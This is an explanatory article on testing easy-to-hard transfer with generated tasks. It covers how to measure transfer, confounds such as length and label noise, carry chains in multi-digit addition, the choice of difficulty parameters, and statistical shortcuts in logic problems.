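# Easy-to-hard transfer in generated tasks that change difficulty and keep the surface the same

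## Why researchers train on easy problems and test on hard ones

Easy-to-hard transfer is success on hard problems after training only on easy ones. To test for it, machine learning researchers sort problems of one kind by difficulty, train a model on the easy ones and count how many of the hard ones it solves. Some tests use a natural task, meaning one whose problems people wrote or collected, such as exam questions or software work. Others use a generated task, in which a computer program produces every problem with its exact answer, and a number called the difficulty parameter sets how hard the problem is. A single problem with its answer is called an instance.

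Researchers train on easy problems and test on hard ones because people can reliably label easy problems with the correct answers a model learns from, but are slow, expensive and often wrong on hard ones. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, cite evidence that PhD holders and PhD students get as many as 40% of problems wrong in sufficiently specialized parts of physics, even though the problems have objective answers. Labeling becomes harder as models become more capable. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give the example of a model that writes a million lines of code so complicated that no human reviewer could reliably tell whether it follows the user's intentions or is safe to run. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for the problem of giving a model a good training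 signal when people struggle to tell whether its output is correct.

Some work on scalable oversight tries to make people better judges, for instance by having other AI systems criticize an answer. Easy-to-hard transfer would take less effort, since people could label only what they label well. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) ask whether a model can excel at harder tasks when humans supervise it only on easier ones. They recreate this situation on a small scale using MATH, a collection of 12,500 competition problems in five levels. They provide solutions and answers for levels 1 to 3, but only the questions for levels 4 and 5. In their main experiments, Burns and colleagues study a related setting, in which a weak model labels all the problems, including the hard ones, and gets some of the labels wrong. In the easy-to-hard setting, the labels are correct but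 cover only the easier problems.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, considers AI agents that would carry out safety research on their own successors. Much of that research has no clear marking scheme, and human judgement of it is systematically flawed. Developers might therefore train the agents on an easier task, such as predicting the outcomes of existing honesty tests, and hope that the skill carries over to designing an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. Nobody can measure this transfer directly without a way to mark the hard task, and developers who had one would no longer strictly need the easier task. The paper proposes two remedies, one of which is to understand generalization well enough to predict it.

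Experiments on easy-to-hard transfer can contribute to that understanding, but they use hard problems with known answers in place of problems whose answers are unknown. Researchers withhold the known answers during training and use them to grade the model afterward. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to problems for which almost no amount of human effort could produce a reliable label, such as unsolved scientific questions.

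### Basic terms

The models in these experiments are neural networks, mathematical functions with many adjustable values called weights. Training adjusts the weights to fit the instances in a training set. The model then answers a test set of instances not used in training, and its accuracy is the share it answers correctly. The test is in distribution if the same process produces both sets, and out of distribution if the test instances come from a different process or from a different range of the same one. Easy-to-hard experiments are deliberately out of distribution. Burns and colleagues class them as covariate shift, which means that the inputs change between training and test but the rule linking an input to its right answer does not. For example, long multiplication follows the same rule for nine digits as for three.

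Most current language models are transformers. A transformer reads text as tokens, which are short pieces such as a word, part of a word or a digit, and represents each token by a list of numbers. It updates each token's list using the lists of other tokens, in a fixed number of rounds called layers. It writes its output one token at a time.

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of instances for a particular purpose. Researchers in this area use the term loosely. Hase and colleagues also apply it to placing eight or ten solved examples in the prompt, which leaves the weights unchanged, and to fitting a small classifier to the network's internal states. "Training on easy data" can therefore mean anything from putting ten examples in a prompt to a full training run.

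In reinforcement learning with a checkable reward, the model produces its own answers, a program scores each one, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In experiments with *REASONING GYM*, a library of more than 100 generated tasks, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) gave a reward of 1.0 for a correct answer and 0.2 for the requested format. A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. The model produces each step from text that includes the earlier steps.

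### Measuring transfer

Raw accuracy on hard problems is a poor measure of transfer, because a pretrained model may solve many of them before any further training. Hase and colleagues therefore define the supervision gap recovered:

supervision gap recovered = (E − U) / (H − U)

U is a model's accuracy on hard test problems without training on the task, H is its accuracy on those problems after training on hard data, and E is its accuracy on them after training on easy data. If U is 40%, H is 80% and E is 70%, the gap recovered is (70 − 40) / (80 − 40), or 75%, so easy data produced three quarters of the improvement that hard data did. A value of 100% means that easy data worked as well as hard data, 0% means that it did not help, and a negative value means that it lowered accuracy.

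The ratio does not measure absolute performance. Accuracies of 4, 8 and 7% in place of 40, 80 and 70% also give 75%, although the model trained on easy data then fails 93% of hard problems. The ratio is also unstable when training on hard data helps only a little. With U at 40, H at 44 and E at 43, it is again 75%, but an error of two points in E moves it to 25% or 125%. With U at 40, H at 80 and E at 70, the same error moves it only to 70% or 80%. This instability occurs in real data, such as StrategyQA, a set of yes/no trivia questions, for which Hase and colleagues estimate the gap recovered at 72%, plus or minus 93 points.

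Researchers also disagree somewhat about the two reference points. Burns and colleagues use a ratio of the same form, the performance gap recovered, with the weak supervisor's accuracy in place of U. Hase and colleagues prefer the untrained strong model, which may already be far more accurate than a trained weak one. Sun and colleagues report no such ratio because models trained only on the easier problems sometimes beat models trained on the full range, in which case H is not a ceiling.

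### What else changes between an easy and a hard exam question

Published findings on natural tasks conflict. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, call them mixed and often contradictory, and suspect that reliance on human judgements of difficulty is one source of the trouble. Two invented science questions show how much else can vary. The easy one might come from a primary school test:

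> Which gas do plants take in to make sugar? (A) helium (B) carbon dioxide (C) neon (D) hydrogen

The hard one might come from a university chemistry exam:

> A student mixes 100 mL of a 0.10 M weak acid (Ka = 1.0 × 10⁻⁵) with 100 mL of 0.050 M sodium hydroxide. Calculate the pH of the mixture at 25 °C and state any approximation you make.

The second question takes more reasoning steps, and the researcher wants to know whether a model trained on questions like the first can handle them. But the model could get the second question wrong for several other reasons.

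| What changes | Easy question | Hard question | Another reason for a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | One short line | More than twice as long | The model handles longer inputs badly |
| Topic | Plants | Acids and bases | The model lacks the chemistry |
| Format | Choose a letter | Work out a number | Training taught the model to reply with a letter |
| Label noise | B, beyond dispute | 5.0, but easy to get wrong | The answer key is wrong |

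The last row is realistic enough. The sodium hydroxide neutralizes exactly half of the acid, which puts the pH at 5.0. An annotator who accounts for the dilution but forgets the neutralization will write 3.15, and the marking program will reject a correct answer.

Easy and hard examples sometimes differ in length by design. Two of the seven hardness measures that Hase and colleagues use are the number of words in the question and the number of characters in the answer. They left out the second measure on StrategyQA because it would have put every "no" on one side of the split and every "yes" on the other. Splits based on other measures may also differ in length. *Smaller Language Models are capable of selecting Instruction-Tuning Training Data* (2024) reports that responses in the hardest 1% of Alpaca, a dataset of instructions and responses, averaged 547 characters, compared with 270 in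 the whole dataset. Difficulty was measured with a 7-billion-parameter model. Kordi and colleagues, who estimate difficulty from the results of thousands of language models, find a correlation between difficulty and answer length of 0.56 on MATH and −0.28 on MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions. Because the sign of the correlation changes between datasets, no general correction for length is available.

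Label noise is harder to spot, because good models keep getting mislabelled instances "wrong", just as they do hard ones. A manual check of 250 samples from the hardest part of Alpaca found six noisy ones (2.4%), whereas a human clean-up of the full dataset had removed 0.47%. Six is a small count, but one would expect a higher rate among the hardest samples. *Differences Between Hard and Noisy-labeled Samples* (2023) avoids this problem by starting from data with no label noise and uniform hardness, then adding noise and hardness in controlled amounts.

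Noisy labels can also inflate the supervision gap recovered. In the worked example above, suppose wrong labels in the hard training data lower H from 80 to 72. E is still 70, so the ratio rises from 75% to about 94%, although the model trained on easy data solves no more problems than before.

Natural test questions may also have appeared in the pretraining text. Hase and colleagues could not rule this out for their four datasets, so some of the correct answers may come from memory. Hard questions are also scarce. The questions they selected from MMLU, another collection of exam questions, included 603 at college level, and they limited most training sets to 160 instances to keep enough hard questions for testing.

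Less obvious features of the text can matter too. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) planted such features in pairs of solutions to school mathematics problems, one correct and one incorrect. They altered one of the two at random by adding punctuation, changing the tense or stating in the prompt that some character agreed with it. The task was still to pick the correct solution. One of the methods they tested was a classifier trained to separate true from false on an easy dataset of number comparisons. Performance fell most where the planted feature was most conspicuous to the model, and no method was reliable across all their tests.

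### What generated tasks are meant to remove

Researchers can hold most of these factors constant by using a generated task. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) describes easy-to-hard generalization as a change in a problem's complexity but not its representation, as when a model trains on three-step planning problems and is tested on five-step ones. One program writes both the easy and the hard instances, so topic and format need not change. A program also computes or checks the answers, which prevents label noise as long as the program is correct. Because the generator can produce unlimited hard instances, H no longer depends on a few hundred scarce questions.

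Generating new problems also helps prevent models from relying on memorized answers. Stojanovski and colleagues propose it as a remedy for existing benchmarks, which they describe as fixed in size, quickly memorized or too noisy. However, the solution method is not new to the model, since pretraining text contains many explanations of how to sort a list or search a graph.

Ideally, a task's surface distribution stays constant as its difficulty parameter rises. The surface distribution is the statistics of everything visible without solving the problem: vocabulary, format, length, symbol counts and how often each answer occurs. If none of these changes, a drop in accuracy on the hard instances has far fewer possible explanations. Stojanovski and colleagues partly achieve this by separating difficulty parameters, such as the number of nodes in a graph, from stylistic ones, such as variable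 names and number formats.

Many generators don't keep the surface the same as difficulty changes, usually because harder instances are longer. *RLVE* (2025) gives every task an integer difficulty level, and in its sorting example a higher level means a longer array. *Reasoning Core* (2026) has a single continuous setting for each task that adjusts properties such as proof depth, number of variables and plan length. A longer array adds tokens to the problem and a longer plan adds tokens to the answer, so a model that fails on the harder instances may be failing because of their length.

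## How a generator changes difficulty while the surface stays the same

A generator can make problems harder without making them longer if its difficulty parameter counts something other than size. Multi-digit addition has such a parameter, because some five-digit sums need a carry to travel across most of the number and others need no carry at all. The recipe has five steps, whatever the task:

1. Choose a rule that computes the right answer to every instance, such as column-by-column addition.
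2. Choose a difficulty parameter d, such as the number of columns that a carry crosses.
3. Sample instances separately at each value of d.
4. Match the surface statistics across all values of d. For an instance x, call the list of these statistics s(x). It might hold the prompt length, the answer length and the count of each digit.
5. Compute each answer with the rule from step 1, and discard any instance that doesn't meet the specification.

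The last step requires more components in tasks less regular than addition. *ArgGYM* (2026) generates problems about arguments that other arguments can defeat. One program creates a candidate problem, structural tests check that it contains the intended kind of reasoning, and a symbolic engine computes the answer. The generator rejects any candidate that fails.

Step 4 often requires padding. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) studies multiplication, where products differ in length, and pads every operand with zeros to four digits and every answer to eight. A product of 36 becomes 00000036. All the problems then have the same length, but smaller numbers start with more zeros, so the number of zeros also has to go on the list.

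### The condition and how to check it

The surface is the same at every difficulty if

P(s(x) = v | d = i) = P(s(x) = v | d = j)

for every possible value v and every pair of difficulty levels i and j. Equal averages are not enough, because the whole distribution has to match. The condition also covers the statistics jointly, since two that match separately may still reveal d in combination.

No generator can meet this condition for every statistic, because the difficulty of a sum is itself a function of its digits. A few lines of code can compute that difficulty, and if s(x) included the result, it would differ between easy and hard instances. "The same surface" therefore means the same with respect to a chosen list of statistics, and the useful ones to include are those that a model could pick up without doing the intended reasoning.

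To check a generator, a researcher can train a classifier to predict d from s(x) alone and test it on new instances. If the surface stays the same across four equally common difficulty levels, the classifier should be right about 25% of the time. *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut* (2026) uses the same kind of check to tell original text from generated text in a training set of multiple-choice questions, where the right option comes from an original text and a language model wrote the wrong ones. Two classifiers receive five numbers about each option, including the share of rare words and the variation in sentence length. None of these numbers depends on meaning, so any score above chance means the surfaces differ. The same method can check a generator if the classifiers predict d instead of the text's origin.

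A score at chance does not rule out a leak, because the classifier may be too simple to find the pattern or the relevant statistic may be missing from the list. A score above chance is evidence of a leak, although a model trained on the same data may not rely on it.

### Carries in five-digit addition

Both of these problems add two five-digit numbers and have a five-digit answer:

> 12345 + 23412 = 35757
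>
> 12345 + 27655 = 40000

In the first problem, no column adds up to 10 or more, so each digit of the answer is the sum of its own column. In the second, the units (5 + 5) produce a carry. The tens, hundreds and thousands each add up to 9, so the carry makes each of them 10 and passes to the next column, finally raising the first digit from 3 to 4. A language model normally writes the first digit first, but here that digit depends on the units column.

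Kim and No (2026), in *The Confidence Shortcut*, sort the columns of an addition problem into three types. A column whose digits add up to 8 or less stops any carry from the right. A column that adds up to 10 or more starts a carry, whether or not one arrives. A column that adds up to exactly 9 passes on any carry that arrives. Kim and No define a carry chain as an unbroken run of columns that add up to 9, and its length as the number of columns in the run.

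Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 45 add up to 10 or more and 10 add up to 9. With random digits, the probability that a carry starts in a given column and passes through the next k columns is therefore

0.45 × 0.1^k

For k = 3, as in the second problem, this is 0.00045, or about one sum in 2,200. For k = 10, it is about one in 22 billion. Plain random sampling almost never yields the hard cases, so step 3 is to sample each difficulty separately.

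There are two common ways for a generator to change difficulty while keeping the surface the same. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023) uses rejection sampling, drawing random sums and discarding the surplus until equal numbers of three-digit sums have 0, 1, 2 and 3 carries. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) first draws the length of the carry chain, with every length equally likely, and then draws a random sum that contains a chain of that length. An easy-to-hard experiment needs this kind of sampling for both its hard test set and the hard training set used to obtain H, the upper reference point in the supervision gap recovered.

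The two methods control different quantities. The table adds two more sums to the earlier pair to show how much the number of carries and the length of the chain can differ.

| Problem | Columns that carry | Longest run of columns adding to 9 | Columns to the right that decide the first digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12345 + 23412 = 35757 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 19999 + 19999 = 39998 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 12345 + 27654 = 39999 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
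| 12345 + 27655 = 40000 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

A generator that measures difficulty by counting carries would rate 19999 + 19999 as hard and 12345 + 27654 as easy. In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) found the reverse pattern in two language models, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. They wrote five sets of 100 sums, all with three-digit operands and three-digit answers. The models did well on sums such as 252 + 163 = 415, where the middle column carries without help from the units. They often got the first digit wrong on sums such as 246 + 155 = 401, where a carry from the units makes the middle column carry too, and on sums such as 256 + 142 = 398, which have no carries. In that last sum the middle column adds up to 9, so the first digit depends on whether the units carry, although here they don't. The errors fit a model that works out each digit using only its own column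 and the one to its right.

The phrase "hard carry" can refer to how far a carry propagates or to how many columns carry. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* gives the example 381 + 619 = 1000, where the carry propagates across the whole number. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) gives 999 + 999 = 1998, where every column would carry even without a carry from the column to its right.

Changing one parameter can make problems much harder for a model without changing their length. Kim and No gave every problem two 32-digit operands and a 33-digit answer, and varied only the length of the carry chain. They trained small masked diffusion models, which can fill in the digits of an answer in any order, on 20,000 sums. A model trained with extra weight on the digits it already predicted with high probability solved 99.9% of ordinary sums, 61.8% of those with a carry chain of at least 12 columns,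 and 2.6% of those with a chain of at least 28. With standard training, the same network solved 99.2% of the last group. The two models would have scored almost the same if tested only on ordinary random sums.

This is close to an easy-to-hard experiment, though Kim and No don't present it as one. If the training sums had random digits, 20,000 of them would contain about fifty chains of four or more columns and almost certainly none of twelve columns.

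*The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026) separates the effect of carries from that of input length by changing the number base. In base 6, each digit in the operation it studies passes on the same carry regardless of the carry it receives, so carries cannot propagate far. Inputs are also longer in base 6 than in base 8. The amount of training data models needed to reach 90% accuracy correlated strongly with how carries propagate and only weakly with input length.

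### What still differs between easy and hard sums

The first two example sums have the same length, but their ten operand digits total 27 in the easy sum and 40 in the hard one. Sums with long carries tend to have larger digits. The digits in the four right-hand columns average 3.0 in sums without any carry and about 5.0 in sums where a carry starts in the units and crosses the next three columns. A classifier that received only the digit total would often separate the two groups.

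If d is the number of carries, no generator can fix this completely. Each carry removes ten from one column and adds one to the next, so it lowers the digit total by 9:

number of carries = (total of operand digits − total of answer digits) / 9

In 12345 + 27655 = 40000, the digits of the two operands sum to 40 and the digits of the answer sum to 4, so the number of carries, d, is (40 − 4) / 9 = 4. Holding both digit sums constant therefore also holds d constant.

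Chain length allows a closer match. Suppose the generator fills columns outside a chain with pairs that add up to 8 or less as often as with pairs that add up to 10 or more. Every operand digit from 0 to 9 is then equally likely, as it is inside a chain, and the average column total is 9 in both cases. But every column inside a chain totals exactly 9, so the digit total still varies less when more of the columns belong to a chain. Longer operands make this difference harder to detect because more columns lie outside the chain.

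The answers differ too, because every chain produces a run of zeros or nines. A column that adds up to 9 leaves a 0 in the answer if a carry arrives and a 9 if none does. A model trained only on sums without chains has rarely had to produce answers like 40000 or 39999, and it might fail on them partly because they are unfamiliar. Zeros and nines can also arise in easier ways, and *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples 10 + 10 = 20 and 199 + 199 = 398. A designer could add sums like 10000 + 30000 = 40000 to the easy training set, but the operands would then contain unusual runs of zeros too.

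Even a perfect match on the surface would leave two explanations for a drop in accuracy on long chains. Bie and colleagues tested models including Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on sums of up to 100 digits. Many of the errors occurred at borderline columns, where the total, including any carry, is 9 or 10 and a model wrongly carries or fails to carry. These errors looked largely independent of one another. If a model makes such an error with probability p at each borderline column, it solves a sum with n of them with probability

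(1 − p)^n

Every column in a chain is borderline. If the probability p of an error on each borderline column is 2%, a chain of 28 columns would cut accuracy to about 57%, even if the model had no particular trouble passing information over a distance. Comparing one chain of twelve columns with four separate chains of three would help show whether errors come from the number of borderline columns or from distance, since both cases have twelve borderline columns.

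### Kinds of difficulty parameter

A designer can keep more of the surface fixed in addition than in most tasks. Some parameters that control difficulty in other tasks necessarily change the surface too.

| Kind of parameter | Example | Effect on the surface |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Nodes in a graph, rows in a grid | Changes by definition |
| Reasoning depth | Events that affect the object in question | Can stay fixed if irrelevant events fill the space |
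| Breadth | Candidate conclusions to choose from | More options to read |
| Constraint density | Clues on a Sudoku board | Same board, more empty cells |
| Distractors | Wrong options that break one rule | Can stay fixed if the number of options does |
| Richness of the rules | Kinds of logical statement allowed | Usually new connecting words |

Of the ways a generator can change difficulty, size is the easiest to program but the hardest to interpret. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) used tasks that stay easy for people but become tedious as the parameters grow, and the leading models of that time eventually failed at all of them. A larger instance of such a task needs more of the same work but no new idea. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of generated puzzles in English and Korean, measured the difficulty of its puzzles and found that size alone did not account for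 it. In two types of puzzle, an obvious measure of length shrank as the puzzles became harder. Its harder Sudoku puzzles use the same 9×9 board but give 33 clues instead of 41.

Reasoning depth is the number of sequential steps needed to reach the answer. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) generates short stories in which events change a set of objects, and asks about one of the objects. Depth counts only the events that affect that object, and a separate parameter controls the complexity of everything around it. The generator can produce any of 60 combinations of the two, so a researcher can lengthen the chain of reasoning without adding distracting material, or add distracting material without lengthening the chain. Graph-search generators can similarly keep the size of the graph fixed while varying lookahead, the number of steps that must be searched to tell the right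 first move from the wrong ones. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) sets the depth, breadth and richness of the rules separately in generated logic problems.

Wrong options can make a task harder if they closely resemble the right one. In the visual puzzles of *TACIT Benchmark* (2026), each wrong option breaks exactly one rule, which is meant to stop a model from eliminating options by their general appearance.

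Theory suggests that these parameters are not interchangeable. *Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty* (Boopathy, Liu and colleagues, 2023) considers the fraction of all functions fitting a training set that also work on the test set. The negative logarithm of that fraction measures how much information a learner needs beyond the training data. Under the paper's assumptions, this amount grows exponentially with the number of independent dimensions in which the inputs vary, but only polynomially with the amount of detail in each dimension. Adding a new way for instances to vary may therefore raise difficulty far more than making an existing range finer.

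Transfer experiments are hard to interpret when a single setting changes several parameters at once. If proof depth and the number of variables rise together, a failure on the hard instances could come from either. *Reasoning Core* uses such a setting, as the previous section described. It suits training, where the aim is a smooth supply of harder problems. Where a parameter must be a whole number, *Reasoning Core* rounds at random, so a value of 3.4 would become 3 in 60% of instances and 4 in the rest.

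### When a higher setting does not mean a harder problem

Tasks may not get harder as a generator's "difficulty parameter" increases. Buleshnyi, Zombori and Benedikt (2026), in *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity*, built a generator in which they clearly do not. In its standard yes/no tasks, a neural network receives 10 numbers and predicts 15 yes/no outputs. The correct outputs always satisfy a logical formula made of clauses, such as "output 1 is false, or output 2 is true, or output 3 is true". The clause-to-variable ratio is the number of clauses divided by the number of outputs.

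Buleshnyi and colleagues varied the ratio from 0.5 to 5, trained an ordinary network that doesn't use the formula, and found the task hardest near a ratio of 2. With few clauses, the formula barely restricts the outputs, and the underlying pattern is easy to learn. As the number of clauses grows, fewer outputs remain possible, until predicting the right one is almost trivial. By a rough calculation, about 13,000 of the 32,768 combinations of outputs satisfy the formula at a ratio of 0.5, several hundred at 2, and fewer than ten at 5. The task therefore gets easier at high ratios because the share of each answer has changed, which is a surface effect. The generator discards tasks in which one combination makes up more than half of the instances, but this removes only the extreme cases.

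For outputs that are real numbers, whether a higher ratio makes the task harder depends on the measure. As the ratio rose, predictions came closer to the right values on average but moved further from the set of values the formula allows. Splitting the inputs into more regions, each with its own formula, changed difficulty more reliably, making the task steadily harder for every type of output.

The way the generator handled invalid instances also affected accuracy. The network reached 91% accuracy when the generator discarded instances that broke the formula, and 71% when it instead changed their outputs to the nearest valid ones. Discarding left less variety among the answers. A researcher who used one procedure for easy instances and the other for hard ones could mistake this 20-point gap for an effect of d.

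Accuracy also varies irregularly on addition tasks. Bie and colleagues found that GPT-5 was more accurate on numbers whose length was a multiple of three, because its tokenizer groups digits in threes. Kim and No trained another model on partly completed answers, revealing first the digits it predicted most confidently. That model solved 82.6% of sums with a chain of at least 20 columns, but 90.8% of those with a chain of at least 28. With 500 sums in each group, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Accuracy at every value of d is therefore more informative than one figure for "easy" and one for "hard".

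### Controlling difficulty in 400 grid puzzles

More problems arise when one scheme has to serve many tasks. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a collection of puzzles in which a solver sees a few pairs of colored grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. *Addressing the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus via Procedural Example Generation* (Hodel, 2024) provides, for each of the 400 training tasks, a generator and a program that verifies each example by computing the correct output.

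Every generator accepts a difficulty range between 0 and 1, which controls how it samples quantities such as grid height, number of colors and number of objects. If a grid may have 1 to 30 rows, a range from 1/3 to 1 gives 10 to 30 rows. If a grid may have two to five objects, a range from 0 to 0.5 gives two or three. Hodel suggests using 0 to 0.5 for an easy set and 0.5 to 1 for a hard set, to test whether a model can solve harder examples of the same task.

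He writes that controlling difficulty robustly was "often nontrivial" and calls the result brittle to some degree. The quantities depend on one another, since a smaller grid has room for fewer objects and a grid cannot hold both the largest number of objects and the largest objects. Dividing the range into many narrow levels can leave a level with no permitted values or rule out some examples.

Hodel's alternative is to generate examples first and sort them by difficulty afterward. He offers two formulas, mainly as inspiration. The first averages the random numbers drawn during generation. He calls it heavily flawed, partly because it gives the number of objects the same weight as the number of pixels in a single object. The second averages three fractions: the pixel count divided by 1,800, the color count divided by 10, and the object count divided by the pixel count. All three counts are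 visible without solving the puzzle, so sorting by this formula would separate easy from hard examples by their surface, the opposite of what step 4 requires.

Adding elements to a puzzle also may not make it harder. *BDH-CQ* (2026) examines which ARC tasks a model of that name solves. Of the simple visible properties, grid size best predicted success, but it explained little. On a scale where 0 means no explanatory power, it scored 0.072 on the public tasks and 0.010 on generated ones. For that model, a "hard" set of larger grids would have differed from the easy set mainly in appearance.

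## Statistical cues that let a model skip the reasoning

A generator can set a problem's reasoning depth to 50 and still produce one that a model solves in two steps, because a visible pattern reveals the answer. A shortcut is a rule that predicts the answer from such surface statistics without the intended reasoning. Shortcuts that work at every difficulty make easy-to-hard transfer look better than it is, while those that work only on easy instances make a model fail on hard ones for reasons largely unrelated to their difficulty.

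### Chains of AND, OR and XOR

The simplest examples use logical operations on bits (zeros and ones). AND gives 1 only if both inputs are 1, and OR gives 1 if at least one of them is. Suppose a generator starts with a random bit and applies d operations from left to right, each one an AND or an OR, chosen at random, with a new random bit. The difficulty parameter d looks like a pure measure of reasoning depth. One instance with d = 5 is

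> 1 AND 1 OR 0 AND 0 OR 1 AND 1

Working from left to right gives 1, 1, 0, 1 and finally 1. The last two operations are enough to determine the answer, because OR 1 gives 1 whatever came earlier and AND 1 then leaves that result unchanged.

Half of all operations fix the result like this, since AND 0 always gives 0 and OR 1 always gives 1. The other half, AND 1 and OR 0, pass on the earlier result. The probability that none of the last k operations fixes the result is 2^−k, and a guess is then right half of the time. A model that reads only the last k operations therefore has an accuracy of

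(1 − 2^−k) + ½ × 2^−k = 1 − 2^−(k+1)

This is 75% for k = 1, 87.5% for k = 2 and 93.75% for k = 3, regardless of the chain's depth. A reader working backward through a long chain has to read two operations on average to find the one that fixes the result, whether d is 20 or 2,000. A model trained on chains of five operations could learn to read only the last five and would then score 98.4% on chains of 500. Transfer would look almost complete, even though the model had never carried a result through more than five operations.

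A designer could instead define difficulty as the distance from the end of the chain to the last operation that fixes the result (AND 0 or OR 1). Even then, a network could scan for that operation and copy its bit without working through the chain step by step.

XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, removes the early exit. Changing any bit changes the answer, so a model that ignores even one bit is right only half of the time. However, the grouping of the operations makes no difference:

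> ((1 XOR 0) XOR 1) XOR 1 = 1
>
> (1 XOR 0) XOR (1 XOR 1) = 1

The first expression is three operations deep and the second is two, but each answer depends only on whether the number of ones is odd. A chain of 16 bits takes 15 steps in sequence, or four rounds if the network combines the bits in pairs. Nesting the brackets more deeply therefore doesn't make the problem harder, while adding bits changes the problem's size.

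### Cues in generated logic problems

In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) looked for shortcuts in a less transparent task they call SimpleLogic. Each instance gives some facts about Alice, some if-then rules and a query. The answer is True if the facts and rules prove the query, and False otherwise. In one instance, Alice is shiny, and the rules include "If shiny, then tame", "If tame, then friendly" and "If friendly, then dull". The query is whether Alice is dull. The proof takes three steps, but the instance also contains dozens of irrelevant rules.

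The sentences follow a fixed template, and the meanings of the adjectives don't matter. Each instance uses 5 to 30 adjectives and has at most four rules per adjective, with one to three conditions in each rule. Reasoning depth ranges from 0 to 6. For a True query, it is the depth of the shallowest proof, and for a False query, it is how deep a search must go to rule out every proof.

Zhang and colleagues used BERT, an early pretrained language model. They set its weights by hand to build a version that solves every SimpleLogic problem up to depth 10, which shows that the network is large enough for the task. They then trained BERT on examples to see whether it would learn a correct method.

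The examples could not be a uniform sample of all possible problems, because more than 99.99% of those have the maximum of 30 adjectives and 120 rules. Zhang and colleagues used two other sampling methods. In rule-priority sampling, they chose the numbers of adjectives, facts and rules at random, generated the rules and facts, and then computed the answer. In label-priority sampling, they marked each adjective True or False and then generated rules and facts that agreed with those labels. Either method can produce any SimpleLogic problem. With each method, they generated 80,000 problems at each reasoning depth and trained one model on them. The table gives accuracy in percent by depth.

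| Training sample | Test sample | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-priority | Rule-priority | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 95.5 |
| Rule-priority | Label-priority | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 90.4 | 75.0 | 57.3 |
| Label-priority | Rule-priority | 97.3 | 66.9 | 53.0 | 54.2 | 59.5 | 65.6 | 69.2 |
| Label-priority | Label-priority | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.0 |

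Both models trained on all seven depths, so this experiment does not test easy-to-hard transfer, but it shows how easily such a test could be misread. The rule-priority model's accuracy on label-priority problems falls from 99.8% to 57.3% as depth increases. Depth alone cannot explain this apparent failure to reason deeply, because the same model solves 95.5% of the deepest problems from its own sampling method. The label-priority model's accuracy on rule-priority problems is lowest at depth 2 and improves on deeper ones.

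Training on both samples together did not solve the problem. The resulting model solved at least 95.6% of new instances from the mixture at every depth. But when Zhang and colleagues adjusted label-priority sampling to produce problems with more alternative proofs, the model's accuracy at depth 6 fell to 55.2%, close to guessing.

Zhang and colleagues traced part of BERT's failure on label-priority problems to the number of rules. In the rule-priority sample, the answer is True for 49.9% of instances with 38 rules and 92.7% of those with 80, so a model could do well on instances with many rules by always answering True. To test whether BERT relied on this cue, they discarded instances until True and False were equally common at every number of rules up to 80. At depth 6, the original model scored 88.3% on the balanced instances, compared with 95.5% on the ordinary ones. A model trained on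 balanced instances scored 68.1% on label-priority problems of that depth, compared with 57.3% for the original model.

### Whether a generator can remove every cue

Zhang and colleagues argue that such cues are inherent in logical problems. Adding a rule can make new statements provable but can never make a provable one unprovable. Problems with more rules should therefore have more True answers, whatever the sampling method. The same applies to facts. Rules with more conditions have the opposite effect, because they are harder to satisfy.

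They also argue that removing all the cues together is infeasible, because combined cues predict the answer more strongly. If a share p of a group of instances is True, balancing True and False leaves only 2(1 − p) of the group, so the generator has to produce at least 1 / (2(1 − p)) times as many instances. In the rule-priority sample, 90.8% of instances with 15 facts are True, which requires more than five times as many. Among those whose average rule length is also in a certain narrow range, 97.5% are True, and the factor is 20. If they also have exactly 58 rules, 99.1% are True, and the factor is 55.6.

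The claim that cues are inherent depends on how the generator works. Adding rules to a problem can only help prove the query, but the number of rules correlates with the answer across problems only if the generator chooses rules without regard to the answer. Zhang and colleagues exclude adversarially constructed datasets, and a designer who deliberately balances the answers is doing something similar.

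The cost estimates apply to discarding surplus instances, but a generator can also write True and False problems in matched pairs. In both of these problems, the only fact is that Alice is shiny, and the query is whether she is friendly:

> If shiny, then tame. If tame, then friendly. If proud, then quaint.
>
> If shiny, then tame. If tame, then quaint. If proud, then friendly.

The first answer is True and the second is False, although the generator only exchanged the conclusions of two rules. The problems have the same number of facts and rules, the same rule lengths, and the same words in the same roles. If every problem has a partner like this, True and False are equally common for every combination of values of the three statistics that Zhang and colleagues considered. In denser problems, many exchanges would leave the answer unchanged, so the generator would have to try several, but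 it would not have to discard nearly everything it produced.

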